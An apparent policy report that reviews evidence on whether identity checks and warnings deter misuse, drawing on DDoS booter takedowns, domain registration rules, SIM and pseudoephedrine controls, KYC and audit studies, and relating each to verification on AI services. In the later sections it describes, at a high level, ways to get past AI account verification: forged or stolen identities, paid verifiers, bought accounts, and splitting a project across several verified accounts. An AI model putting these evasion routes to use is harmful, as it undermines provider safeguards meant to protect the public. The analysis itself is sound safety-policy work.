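Researchers have studied actual crime in the market for denial-of-service attacks. In the common distributed form (DDoS), many computers flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Booter customers need little skill, and many want only to knock an opponent out of an online game. They are probably the closest match in this research to the curious novices who might misuse an AI model, and like those novices, they depend on a service that someone else runs.

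Booters are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared the trends in attacks on British and American targets, with both set at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the slope of the trend was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1.

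Attacks on British targets stayed flat until August 2018, then jumped and began to grow again. Collier and colleagues think the adverts caused the pause, because they appeared only in Britain and attacks elsewhere kept rising. The advertising campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Other events could have contributed. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the NCA was also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops. A home visit from the police is a much stronger warning than an advert. On 19 December 2017, just before the campaign, a British court also sentenced a 19-year-old over a large booter called vDOS, and attacks on British targets were about 20 per cent lower for three weeks.

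Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked by making people weigh the risk of punishment. Booter users commonly told one another that the attacks did little harm and were more or less legal, and the adverts contradicted this. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) calls the approach "influence policing" and traces it to British campaigns against radicalisation. If Collier and colleagues are right about how the adverts worked, a notice on an AI service might put off a teenager who thinks that crashing a school's website is a prank, but a fraudster would learn nothing new from it.

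Later campaigns did not reproduce the British result. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns that police ran in 2021 and 2022 in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. For each one, they compared the change in attacks with the change in similar countries without adverts, using the same source of attack data as Collier and colleagues. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks rose by 29.6 per cent during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36.1 per cent during the Portuguese one.

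These estimates were too imprecise to prove that adverts are useless. In Denmark attacks fell by about 27 per cent, which would be a large effect if real, but the fall was not statistically significant. The campaigns also reached only people searching from the country where they ran. In records from one booter, 48 per cent of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. At that rate, adverts that deterred a fifth of Dutch buyers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about a tenth. The Norwegian campaign ended early when Google suspended it for an alleged breach of its advertising rules.

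Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the adverts may have worked in Britain only in combination with the home visits, or that the original finding may not have been robust. The British adverts all contained a deterrent message, whereas some of the later ones appealed to conscience, such as by asking whether readers wanted to spoil their friends' games. In an earlier Dutch test, the social appeals attracted the most clicks, though clicks don't show that the adverts changed anyone's mind.

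### Closing the websites

Police have also taken down booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests. Attacks worldwide were then about a third lower for ten weeks, according to Collier and colleagues. Reports of court sentences had no consistent effect on attacks.

The closure of a large booter called Webstresser in April 2018 shows how hard such data are to interpret. Attacks fell significantly on American and German targets but not on Russian ones. Collier and colleagues think this difference might reflect Russia's attitude to extradition, which would fit the theory that people beyond the reach of the courts are harder to deter. But attacks on British targets did not fall significantly either, although police had arrested an alleged administrator in Britain. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably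 as revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the largest of these operations in *Assessing the Aftermath*. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American authorities charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old in Britain. On 5 May 2023 police seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost an address in December and come back.

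Before the December seizures, the NCA had set up decoy booters. People who registered learned that the police ran the sites, and a few received a visit at home. The NCA wanted customers to wonder whether the next booter they tried also belonged to the police. The decoys attracted 7,001 visits in two months, but interest faded within about a week of the peak.

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Most of the sites that returned in December kept nearly the same name, but they received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the seized sites had. Some customers may have been frightened, and others may never have found the new address.

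Attacks fell much less than visits did. Vu and colleagues used four separate counts of attacks, because each misses some. The Netscout row covers only UDP attacks, the type most closely associated with booters.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before December seizures | Weekly attacks after | Significant fall the Christmas before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | Yes |
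| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Netscout, a security company | 100,000 | 70,000 | Yes |
| The booters' own counters | 55 million | 45 million | No |

Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent overall after the December seizures. The fall lasted about six weeks at most, and the seizures in May had no significant effect on any of the four counts. They treat their estimate as an upper bound because attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the counts had also fallen significantly a year earlier, when there were no seizures.

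Attacks recovered even though the returning sites remained unpopular, so some customers probably moved to new or smaller booters. An AI provider that looked only at its own records would similarly miss users switching to another service.

The operation did leave some people more worried. On a popular hacking forum, more users expected arrests than in discussions five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. Some operators left the business, and one called the income risky and unsustainable. This evidence comes from a small number of posts, and people who post about their fears may not be typical.

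Most of the customers did little to hide their identity. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies or similar services that hide a user's address, and none came through Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, infers that typical customers are young and inexperienced. If so, many of them were already easy to trace and bought attacks anyway, perhaps because they didn't realise it or didn't expect the police to bother with them. Asking such people for a passport could make them realise they can be traced, but it wouldn't change their view of what the police would do.

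### Lawful users who hold back

People also change their behaviour when they have done nothing wrong. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing leaked documents about the US government's internet surveillance. Views dropped suddenly after the revelations, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Reading these articles is lawful, and most of the readers were presumably students, journalists or curious people.

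Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar change in Google searches, using data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. People searched less for terms that others had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so other events in 2013 may have contributed, but together they suggest that ordinary people change their behaviour when they think they are being watched.

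Lawful users of an AI service far outnumber misusers, so even a slight effect on lawful users could matter. In a hypothetical example, a million people use a model and 1,000 of them intend to misuse it. If a notice deters 20 per cent of the misusers and 1 per cent of everyone else, it stops 200 people from misusing the model and discourages 9,990 from asking lawful questions. Preventing one attack may outweigh the loss of many lawful questions, but some of those questions would come from security staff trying to understand a flaw in their own systems.

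### A notice attached to an AI request

The decoy trials suggest that a warning such as "your verified identity is attached to this request" should appear before the user sends the request, when they can still turn back without losing anything. They also suggest that the warning would have little effect on automated requests.

Unlike every warning in these studies, the notice would come from a provider that has the user's name. An intruder who reads that the police may receive evidence can reasonably doubt that it will lead to an arrest. Someone who has just photographed their own passport has less reason to doubt it, so the weak results for banners don't rule out a larger effect from the notice. But the effect may fade as users repeatedly see the notice without consequences.

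A provider could test this by showing the notice to a random half of its verified users and counting how many requests its safety systems flag in each group. Everyone in the trial would already have passed the identity check, so a difference between the groups could not come from refusing people access. But the trial would measure only the effect of the notice. To measure the effect of the check itself, the provider would have to choose at random who must verify, and follow those who refuse as well as those who agree.

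A provider would also learn little from such a trial about the most serious misuse, because it is rare. If one user in 100,000 sought help with a major attack, a trial with a million people in each group would include about ten such users per group. Even if the notice stopped half of them, a difference between ten and five could easily be chance. The provider might never collect enough cases to learn whether the notice deters people planning to kill, although it could learn fairly quickly whether the notice deters bored teenagers.

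## What happened when other services began to require identification

Internet domain names are the closest parallel to access to AI models, because some countries began to demand identity documents from buyers and researchers could count the misuse that followed. A domain name is a website's address, such as example.com. Criminals buy them in bulk because spam emails and fake bank pages need an address to send victims to, and security companies soon put each one on a blocklist. One organisation, called a registry, keeps the list of names for each ending, such as .com or China's .cn, and sets the rules. Companies called registrars sell the names to the public and, like the provider of a hosted model, can refuse a customer.

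### Paper forms for Chinese names

For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain name cost one yuan (12 to 15 US cents), and buyers needed few documents. The Chinese registry announced stricter rules on 11 December 2009 and enforced them from 14 December. Applicants had to submit a written form with a business licence and an identity card, and private individuals could no longer register names, according to Krebs on Security (2010).

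Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the spammers' response from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010. They collected spam from three networks of decoy addresses, recorded the endings of the domain names it linked to, and compared the results with a widely used blocklist. They also looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000 of these domain names.

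New spam registrations in .cn almost stopped within days. Spammers had rarely used Russia's .ru, but they registered a burst of .ru names in December, and from mid-January they were buying about as many as they had once bought in .cn. Their old .cn names still worked, so they kept appearing in spam for another six weeks, until .ru names replaced them within a single week in late January. Liu and colleagues think the spammers had been using up their stock of .cn names. The total volume of spam did not change.

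By late March 2010, the move away from .cn was almost complete. In one day's spam, a researcher found more than 1,870 recently registered domain names that led to rogue pharmacies, Krebs on Security reported. Of these, 1,366 ended in .ru, 491 in .com and only 18 in .cn. Judging by its own records alone, the Chinese registry could have claimed near-total success, even though people were receiving as much spam as before.

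Spammers faced a higher price for .cn names as well as the identity rule. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, or about $10. A spammer who used 1,000 names a day would have paid at most $150 a day at the old promotional price and about $10,000 at the new one, which might have driven him away even without the identity rule. Liu and colleagues conclude that spammers are sensitive to price, and describe .ru as the next cheapest domain ending.

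The timing also casts doubt on whether the identification requirement caused the fall in new .cn registrations, because much of the fall came before the announcement. Liu and colleagues suggest that some spammers may have had inside knowledge, but something else could have started the fall. A general lull in spamming is unlikely to explain it, because spammers kept registering .com, .net and .org names at a steady rate.

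Switching from .cn to .ru was easy for spammers because addresses ending in either serve their purpose equally well. AI models are less interchangeable. Many models can write a phishing email, so an identity check by one provider would probably just send someone who wants one to another provider. But only a few models may be good enough to help with a difficult attack on a well-defended network, and checks on those would be harder to get around.

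The same study also covers a campaign against domain names already in use. In September 2010 the large registrar eNom agreed to act against illegal online pharmacies identified by the company LegitScript. Liu and colleagues had a list of 1,223 .com names at eNom that spammers had used to advertise pharmacies. By late January, eNom had disabled 825 of them, and the owners had moved 151 to other registrars. This hurt the spammers more directly than the Chinese rule, which had let them keep their old names. But eNom held only 9 per cent of the pharmacy names in the full sample, so it could not act against most of them.

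### Passports for Russian names

Russia adopted a similar identity rule soon after the spammers arrived. From 1 April 2010, buyers had to identify themselves to a registrar before registering a .ru name, according to Bloomberg Law's *Changes to Rules of Domain Registration Take Effect* (2010). Individuals had to send a copy of a passport, and companies had to send their registration papers. The day before the rule took effect, Gary Warner, who studied spam at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Krebs on Security that he was looking forward to an exodus like the one from China.

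Spammers' use of .ru domain names doesn't seem to have fallen after the passport rule began in April 2010. That August, a third of the distinct domain names that M86 Security saw in spam ended in .ru, more than any other ending, as Prince (2010) reported in *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. Nearly all of these .ru names came from two registrars, one of which let customers register up to 600 names at a time. In November, Softpedia (2010) wrote that the passport rule had had "little to no effect". These reports don't use a single method to compare .ru names before and after April, so they could have missed a modest fall.

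It is unclear why two similar rules had such different results. Price may be one reason, since prices rose in China and none of the reports mentions a similar rise in Russia. Enforcement may be another, and an M86 executive considered it a bigger problem than the rules themselves. Russian applicants sent scans, whereas the Chinese registry required paper documents. Registrars earn money on every sale, so they have little reason to check scans closely.

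The Chinese success did not last either. In *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report*, Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) found 177,374 .cn names used by spammers on blocklists in the second quarter of 2021, more than for any other ending except .com. China's registry still requires identity checks, according to *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) by ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. ICANN takes the contrast between .cn and Denmark's .dk as a sign that the quality of the checks and the circumstances around them matter.

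### Electronic identity for Danish names

In November 2017 DIFO, the foundation responsible for .dk, commissioned an analysis that found 3,075 suspected scam web shops, or 6.73 per cent of all active web shops with .dk names. These shops look normal but sell counterfeit goods. DIFO then tightened its identity checks, and a repeat of the analysis at the end of March 2018 found 475, or about 1 per cent, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that only about 50 remained after the checks were tightened again for foreign customers.

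Danish customers had to identify themselves with NemID, then the national electronic ID. DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) describes a risk score for foreign customers, based on factors such as international spam records and patterns from more than 2,000 earlier seizures of .dk domain names. Foreign customers with no sign of risk got the name immediately. Those with a low risk score could also use it immediately, but would lose it if they didn't send identity documents within 30 days. High-risk applicants had to send the documents before the name would work.

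This is the best result for identity checks in the domain-name evidence, but most of it looks like denial rather than deterrence. By June 2018 DIFO had removed 3,816 names because their holders had not documented their identity. That is more than the fall of 2,600 in suspected scam shops, so removals alone could account for the fall, although some removed names may have belonged to honest people who ignored the request. Police were also seizing .dk names through the courts. Some scammers may have stayed silent because they were afraid to give their names, but the counts don't distinguish them from scammers who had no convincing documents to send.

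The Danish figures also don't show what the scammers did next. DIFO acknowledged that removing a domain name does not stop the production of counterfeit goods. A shop that lost its .dk name could reopen under .com and keep selling to Danes. Illegal sites aimed at Danes seem to mostly use other endings. According to the registry, now called Punktum dk, only 7 of the 3,578 names that Danish telecoms companies must block by court order end in .dk, while 1,009 end in .com. But the authorities may have less need to block a .dk name, because they can ask the registry to suspend it.

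Misuse of .dk names has stayed low. Bayer and colleagues found 168 .dk names on blocklists in the second quarter of 2021 and judged that criminals had registered only 15 of them. The other 153 apparently belonged to honest owners whose websites had been hacked. The method could not check for mass registrations in .dk and may have missed some criminal ones. Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or card details, still appear under .dk. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, matched 762 .dk names to a phishing blocklist that covered 2024 and most of 2025. There are about 1.3 million .dk names in all.

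Identity checks may not be the only reason for the low numbers. Bayer and colleagues name price as another possible reason, since a .dk name cost at least $9 in 2021, when criminals could buy names with some other endings for about a dollar. European Union country endings as a group accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the abused names they found.

The hacked websites are also a form of displacement if criminals who can't register a domain name take over someone else's website instead. The equivalent on an AI service would be stealing a verified account, a risk that OpenAI's hardware keys are meant to reduce.

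The Danish procedure also shows why the timing of a check matters. New Danish registrants now have 30 days to verify themselves before the registry suspends their domain names, according to Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants*. Spammers in 2010 generally advertised a name for only a couple of hours, so a criminal with a false address could finish long before the deadline. Punktum dk plans to cut the period to ten days or less for names that receive a complaint or turn up in its monitoring. Similarly, if an AI provider asks for a passport only after flagging an account, someone whose misuse takes a few hours could finish before the check.

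### A comparison across many sellers

China and Denmark each changed several things at once. A larger study, *INFERMAL* (2025) by Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, compared many registrars with different rules to see which features went with more phishing. It used domain names collected from three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. To isolate names that criminals had registered themselves, it kept only those less than 90 days old that a registry or registrar later shut down, which left about 28,000. It had details of the registrar's prices and services for 14,474 of these, which covered 31 registrars and 165 domain endings.

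They recorded 73 features of the registrars and endings, such as price, means of payment and checks on the buyer's details, then merged or dropped many of them to leave 14 variables. Their first model predicts the number of malicious names for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. It has the form

log(expected number of malicious names) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

where each x is a variable and each b is the weight that the data give it. If a variable rises by one, the model multiplies the expected number by e to the power of b. The weight for registration restrictions is −1.005, and e to that power is 0.37, so the model expects 63 per cent fewer malicious names where there are restrictions. The margin of error runs from 44 to 76 per cent.

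Each dollar of discount was associated with 49 per cent more malicious domain names. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register names automatically through an API had about five times as many (401 per cent more). Checking that the buyer's email address or phone number worked was associated with 70 per cent fewer.

The 63 per cent is easy to mistake for the effect of identity checks. "Restrictions" combines 14 features, and only one of them is a requirement to show identification. Four others concern ties to a place or group:

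- a local presence
- ties to a region
- ties to a community
- ties to a group

Three of the restrictions limit who may buy a domain, by excluding certain nationalities, admitting only members of a profession, or admitting only an organisation and its affiliates. The rest cover age limits, content rules, infrastructure requirements, a required commitment, sale through a single registrar, and domain endings that are not available at all. An ending reserved for lawyers would count as restricted even if the registrar never checked identity documents. ICANN's summary nevertheless attributes the 63 per cent to identity verification, registration delays and checks on business customers.

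The percentages are correlations, as ICANN says of the figure for APIs. Free security certificates, for example, were associated with 81 per cent fewer malicious names, which makes little sense as an effect because the certificates help a fake site look trustworthy. The price figures are also odd. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49 per cent more malicious names, but a regular price one dollar lower was associated with only about 7 per cent more. A phisher saves the same dollar either way, so discounts probably coincide with something else that attracts criminals, such as a registrar's general eagerness for quick sales.

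Sales volume may explain part of the pattern, and none of the 14 variables measures how many domain names a registrar sells under each ending. A popular registrar will sell more names to everyone, including phishers. Few people of any kind will buy names under an ending that is open only to members of a profession.

Nosyk and colleagues partly address this with a second model, which estimates the odds that a name is malicious by comparing the malicious names with about 15,400 names that did not appear on blocklists. Restrictions were associated with 19 per cent lower odds, far less than the 63 per cent in the first model. APIs and checks on email addresses and phone numbers had no statistically significant association with the odds. Honest customers apparently favour registrars with APIs too, so the fivefold figure is weak evidence of what phishers in particular want.

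Neither model can show whether restrictions made phishers give up, because the data include only phishers who managed to buy a domain name. A phisher who avoided a strict registrar and bought from a lax one would be counted under the lax one. Even if every phisher deterred by a strict registrar had gone to a lax one, the first model would still have shown a large benefit from restrictions. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registrar introduced such rules, criminals might turn to stolen identities or hacked websites.

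Fast removal did little to drive phishers to other registrars. The malicious domain names that the researchers did not report stayed online for an average of about an hour after appearing on a blocklist, and registrars that acted faster did not have fewer of them. Phishers can steal enough passwords in an hour to make a domain name worth buying. This suggests that quick bans may not deter misuse of AI, at least when the user needs only a few answers and can cheaply open another account.

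### Real names behind online comments

South Korea tried an identity check similar to an AI provider's. From July 2007 the largest portals and news sites had to verify users against their national registration numbers before letting them comment. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Commenters could still appear under a nickname, but the site had a record of their identity that the police could obtain.

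Early government surveys found that malicious comments fell by only one or two percentage points, from about 15 per cent of all comments. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) compared comments before and after the rule and found a larger fall, of up to 30 per cent, in swearing and similar conduct. Most of the fall came from people who had posted only once or twice, and heavy users hardly changed. That fits the idea that checks deter casual misusers most. But the study had no comparison group without the rule, and some rude occasional commenters may have stopped posting or gone elsewhere.

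South Koreans could easily switch to foreign sites. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube to avoid verifying names, but users could restore both by choosing another country in their settings. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the Korean sites Nate and Cyworld. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the name-verification rule in August 2012. The court found no clear reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

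### Registered SIM cards

Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a prepaid SIM card, often in the hope of reducing kidnapping, extortion and terrorism. In *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016), the mobile operators' association GSMA reported no empirical evidence that the requirement directly reduces crime. The GSMA has an interest in this conclusion because operators pay for much of the checking, but the lack of good studies makes it hard for either side to prove its case.

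Mexico is the GSMA's main example. It began to register mobile users in 2009 and abandoned the scheme about three years later. Between 2009 and 2010, extortion calls rose by 40 per cent and kidnappings by 8 per cent. Violence between drug gangs was growing at the same time, and crime might have risen even more without the register, so these figures don't prove that registration failed. Mexican legislators concluded that they had been wrong to expect criminals to use phones registered in their own names. Some Mexicans registered their phones in the name of the president, Felipe Calderón, and a criminal could also steal a phone or use a foreign SIM card.

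### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines, is also used to make methamphetamine. In the mid-2000s American states began to restrict its sale, and since September 2006 federal law has required buyers to show photo identification and sign a logbook. The law also limits each buyer to 3.6 grams a day. Like the provider of a monitored AI account, the seller checks who the customer is, limits what they can get and keeps a record that the police can use.

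The states acted at different times, so researchers could compare those that had already introduced restrictions with those that had not. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) found that the restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but found no corresponding change in the drug's price, purity or consumption. Small local laboratories closed, but large suppliers, many of them in Mexico, continued to meet demand.

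This design is stronger than those in the other cases, but it measures the combined effect of all the restrictions. Many states also moved the medicine behind the counter and limited how much each person could buy, so the whole 36 per cent can't be attributed to identification. The restrictions were still beneficial, because home laboratories cause fires and poison the people who live in them.

The makers later adapted. Police nationwide reported about 24,000 laboratories, dump sites and similar finds in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and about 15,000 in 2010. In *Drug Control* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office attributed the rise partly to a simpler way of making small batches and partly to "smurfing", in which a group of people each buy a permitted amount. Each buyer can show a genuine driving licence. A criminal group could split a harmful project among several verified AI accounts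 in the same way, and each account's access log would show only part of it.

### Banks and dirty money

Banks have the longest experience of KYC, and people still disagree about whether it works. Critics point to how little criminal money authorities recover. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion worldwide in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of it. In *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), the European police agency Europol estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), Pol argued that the rules have almost no effect on criminal finances and cost businesses far more than governments recover.

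These percentages divide the amount seized, which is fairly well known, by a very uncertain total, because nobody can count the money criminals have hidden. They also leave out prevention. Suppose a drug gang pays a launderer 10 per cent of its income, and KYC makes laundering so risky that the fee rises to 20 per cent. The gang now keeps 80 per cent instead of 90, and some of its members may look for other work, but the authorities haven't seized any more money. KYC could therefore have a useful deterrent effect or none at all when the seizure rate is low.

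Supporters of the rules have no good measure of their effect either. International inspectors grade countries on whether they have the right laws and institutions. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, found that these evaluations gave little sound evidence about whether laundering had fallen. Counting the reports that banks file about suspicious customers doesn't help much, since a bank that fears a fine may report almost anything. Criminals can bypass banks with cash and traded goods, or open accounts through anonymous shell companies.

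An AI provider could face the same dispute if it cited its number of bans as proof that verification worked. That number can rise even when misuse falls, and it excludes anyone who was deterred.

### The cases side by side

Access to AI probably most resembles the Chinese and Korean cases when other models can do the same job. The pseudoephedrine case is a better guide to small-scale misusers who depend on one restricted product, but even in that case the larger suppliers continued to operate. In the table, "unknown" means that none of the studies and reports above measured the item.

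| Case | What the seller or site checked | Ease of switching | What fell | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's .cn names, 2009 | Paper form, business licence and identity card | Very easy: other endings worked as well | New spam registrations in .cn, almost to nothing; the price also rose | Spam names, to .ru; total spam unchanged |
| Russia's .ru names, 2010 | Copy of a passport or company papers | Very easy | Little or nothing, according to press reports | No exodus visible by August 2010 |
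| Denmark's .dk names, 2017–18 | Electronic identity for Danes; documents from riskier foreigners | Easy, but a shop lost its Danish address | Suspected scam shops, from 3,075 to 475 and later about 50 | Unknown |
| South Korean comments, 2007–12 | National registration number | Easy: foreign sites were exempt in practice | Malicious comments, slightly; swearing by up to 30 per cent | Some users, to foreign sites |
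| Mexican SIM cards, from 2009 | Identity of the phone's user | Easy: stolen phones and foreign cards | No visible fall in extortion or kidnapping | Unknown |
| US pseudoephedrine, mid-2000s | Photo identification, with a logbook and purchase limits | Hard for small makers, easy for drug users | Laboratories, by 36 per cent, with a later national rebound | Production, to large suppliers; buying, to groups |
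| Bank KYC | Identity, risk and transactions | Moderate: cash, traded goods and shell companies | Disputed, because nobody can measure laundering well | Some money, to other channels; amount unknown |

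## Tests of identity checks: false papers, borrowed names and wrongful refusals

Nobody can measure laundered money accurately, but researchers can pose as suspicious customers and see whether a business asks who they are. The results matter for deterrence because someone who expects to pass a check under a false name has little reason to fear being identified.

### Buying an anonymous company by email

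The largest of these tests involved shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. Criminals use them to hide who controls money. The rules of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, require authorities to be able to trace every company to its real owner, so firms that set up companies are supposed to identify their customers.

For *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013) posed as consultants and asked 1,264 firms in 182 countries to set up a company confidentially. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives results for a larger set of 7,146 emails sent to almost 3,800 firms around 2010 and 2011. A firm failed if it offered to form the company without photo identification, complied partly if it asked for a scan of a passport, and complied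 fully if it asked for a certified copy.

About 60 per cent of the emails got no reply. Of the firms that answered, 22 per cent asked for no identification at all. A customer would have had to email 11 firms on average to find one that didn't ask. The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails, and the average was 10. The two rounds covered different firms, so the small drop from 11 to 10 may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter laws.

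Firms in rich countries were worse at checking identity than firms in offshore centres. It took about 10 emails to find a firm offering an anonymous company in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and more than 25 offshore. Few American firms replied, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to skip identification. The researchers also varied customers' nationalities and stories to make some look riskier, but the firms hardly reacted.

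In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) tested whether reminding the firms of their duties changed how they responded. They emailed 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms and randomly chose which emails would mention the international rules. Some of those emails also warned of legal penalties, and others appealed to the conduct expected of reputable businesspeople. Across the whole sample, mentioning the rules made little difference, even with a warning or appeal added. Only firms in tax havens reacted clearly.

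These experiments measured whether firms ask for identification. The researchers broke off contact once a firm had stated its requirements and never sent any documents, so the experiments did not test whether firms can recognise a forgery. In an earlier audit, one of the researchers had continued to the last step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements along the way.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for documents from the users they choose to verify, so they would pass this test where it applies. The results matter more when a provider verifies organisations, because the public registers it might consult can be unreliable. Britain and the European Union have set up registers of companies' real owners, but Findley and colleagues point out that these require no proof. The British register has listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An old shell company could also satisfy the one-year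 registration rule for Anthropic's Red Team tier, though it would still have to meet the other requirements.

### Test orders for synthetic DNA

Suppliers of synthetic DNA are in a position closer to an AI provider's, because nearly all their customers are honest but a very few could do great harm. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered DNA related to a dangerous virus and a toxin from 38 suppliers for *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. All the items were legal to sell, and law-enforcement officials knew about the test. The buyer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a nonprofit that had no laboratory. US guidance advised suppliers who recognised such an order to check with the customer's institution that the research was legitimate.

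Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped, and only one of them asked for evidence that anyone had authorised the work. In most cases, Edison and colleagues could not tell whether a supplier had missed the problem or noticed it and shipped anyway. Several suppliers later said they had noticed but shipped because the orders were legal and they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they asked questions. Weeks after the police were due to speak to the suppliers, the team tested eight American firms again. All eight shipped, and none verified the buyer's identity.

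IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from a US think tank that wants mandatory screening, acknowledges that experts hotly debated this test's method. It adds that several unpublished tests also found screening inadequate. Almost no supplier checked the buyer's identity, so the figure of 36 out of 38 is not an error rate for identity checks.

Cost is part of the reason. Somebody has to check publications, affiliations and sanctions lists to judge whether a customer has a legitimate purpose. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, with no loss of accuracy. Trusted-access programmes for AI models involve similar work. A legal duty may also lead to more screening than goodwill does. Edison and colleagues report that more suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools after France's rules on such DNA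 became widely known in 2024.

IFP argues that screening can deter people even if some suppliers don't do it. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. In IFP's model of DNA sales, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly beyond 50 or 60 per cent, provided that buyers can't tell who screens. The argument applies better to hidden monitoring of AI accounts than to identity checks, because AI companies publish help pages about their checks and users find out at once whether a service wants a passport.

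### Four ways to use a false name

Someone intent on misuse can get past an identity check by using a forged identity, using a stolen one, paying a real person to verify, or taking over an account that somebody else has verified. A document check can in principle catch only forged identities.

| Method | What is false | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | The document | Inspection of the document, or a query to the authority that issued it |
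| Stolen identity | The link between the document and the applicant | Comparison of faces, and a test that a live person is in front of the camera |
| Real person paid to verify | Nothing at the time of the check | Later monitoring, or a repeated selfie |
| Verified account sold or taken over | Nothing at the time of the check | A sign-in key against theft; monitoring or a repeated selfie against a sale |

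Some cases, such as morphs, fall between these. A morph is a portrait blended from two people's faces, and if it gets into a genuine passport, both people may match it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that detects morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH* scores each program by the share of morphs it misses when set to flag no more than 3 in 1,000 unmorphed portraits.

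The four methods also leave investigators with different evidence. A forged name may not lead to anyone, and a stolen one leads to a victim. A paid helper is a real person the police can question, and may have a job and a clean record to protect. An identity check might therefore deter some people from renting out their names, even if it doesn't deter the gang that wants to rent them. Someone who sells a verified OpenAI account can also hand over its hardware key.

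### Forged documents

The best evidence on whether software can spot forged documents comes from tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In the first round, the department tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake identity cards from American states. It recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10 per cent but did not publish detailed results, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

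In a newer round, DHS tested seven systems, whose makers it did not name, and set a minimum standard for each kind of error. Five systems accepted too many fakes to meet the standard, and four refused too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system accepted more than 10 per cent of the fakes but less than 3 per cent of the genuine documents.

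Only one system met the minimum standard on every measure, and Microblink, which sells identity verification software, says that system was its own. In *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, the company reports that its system accepted 0.88 per cent of fakes and refused 3.15 per cent of genuine documents. Another system refused only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of fakes.

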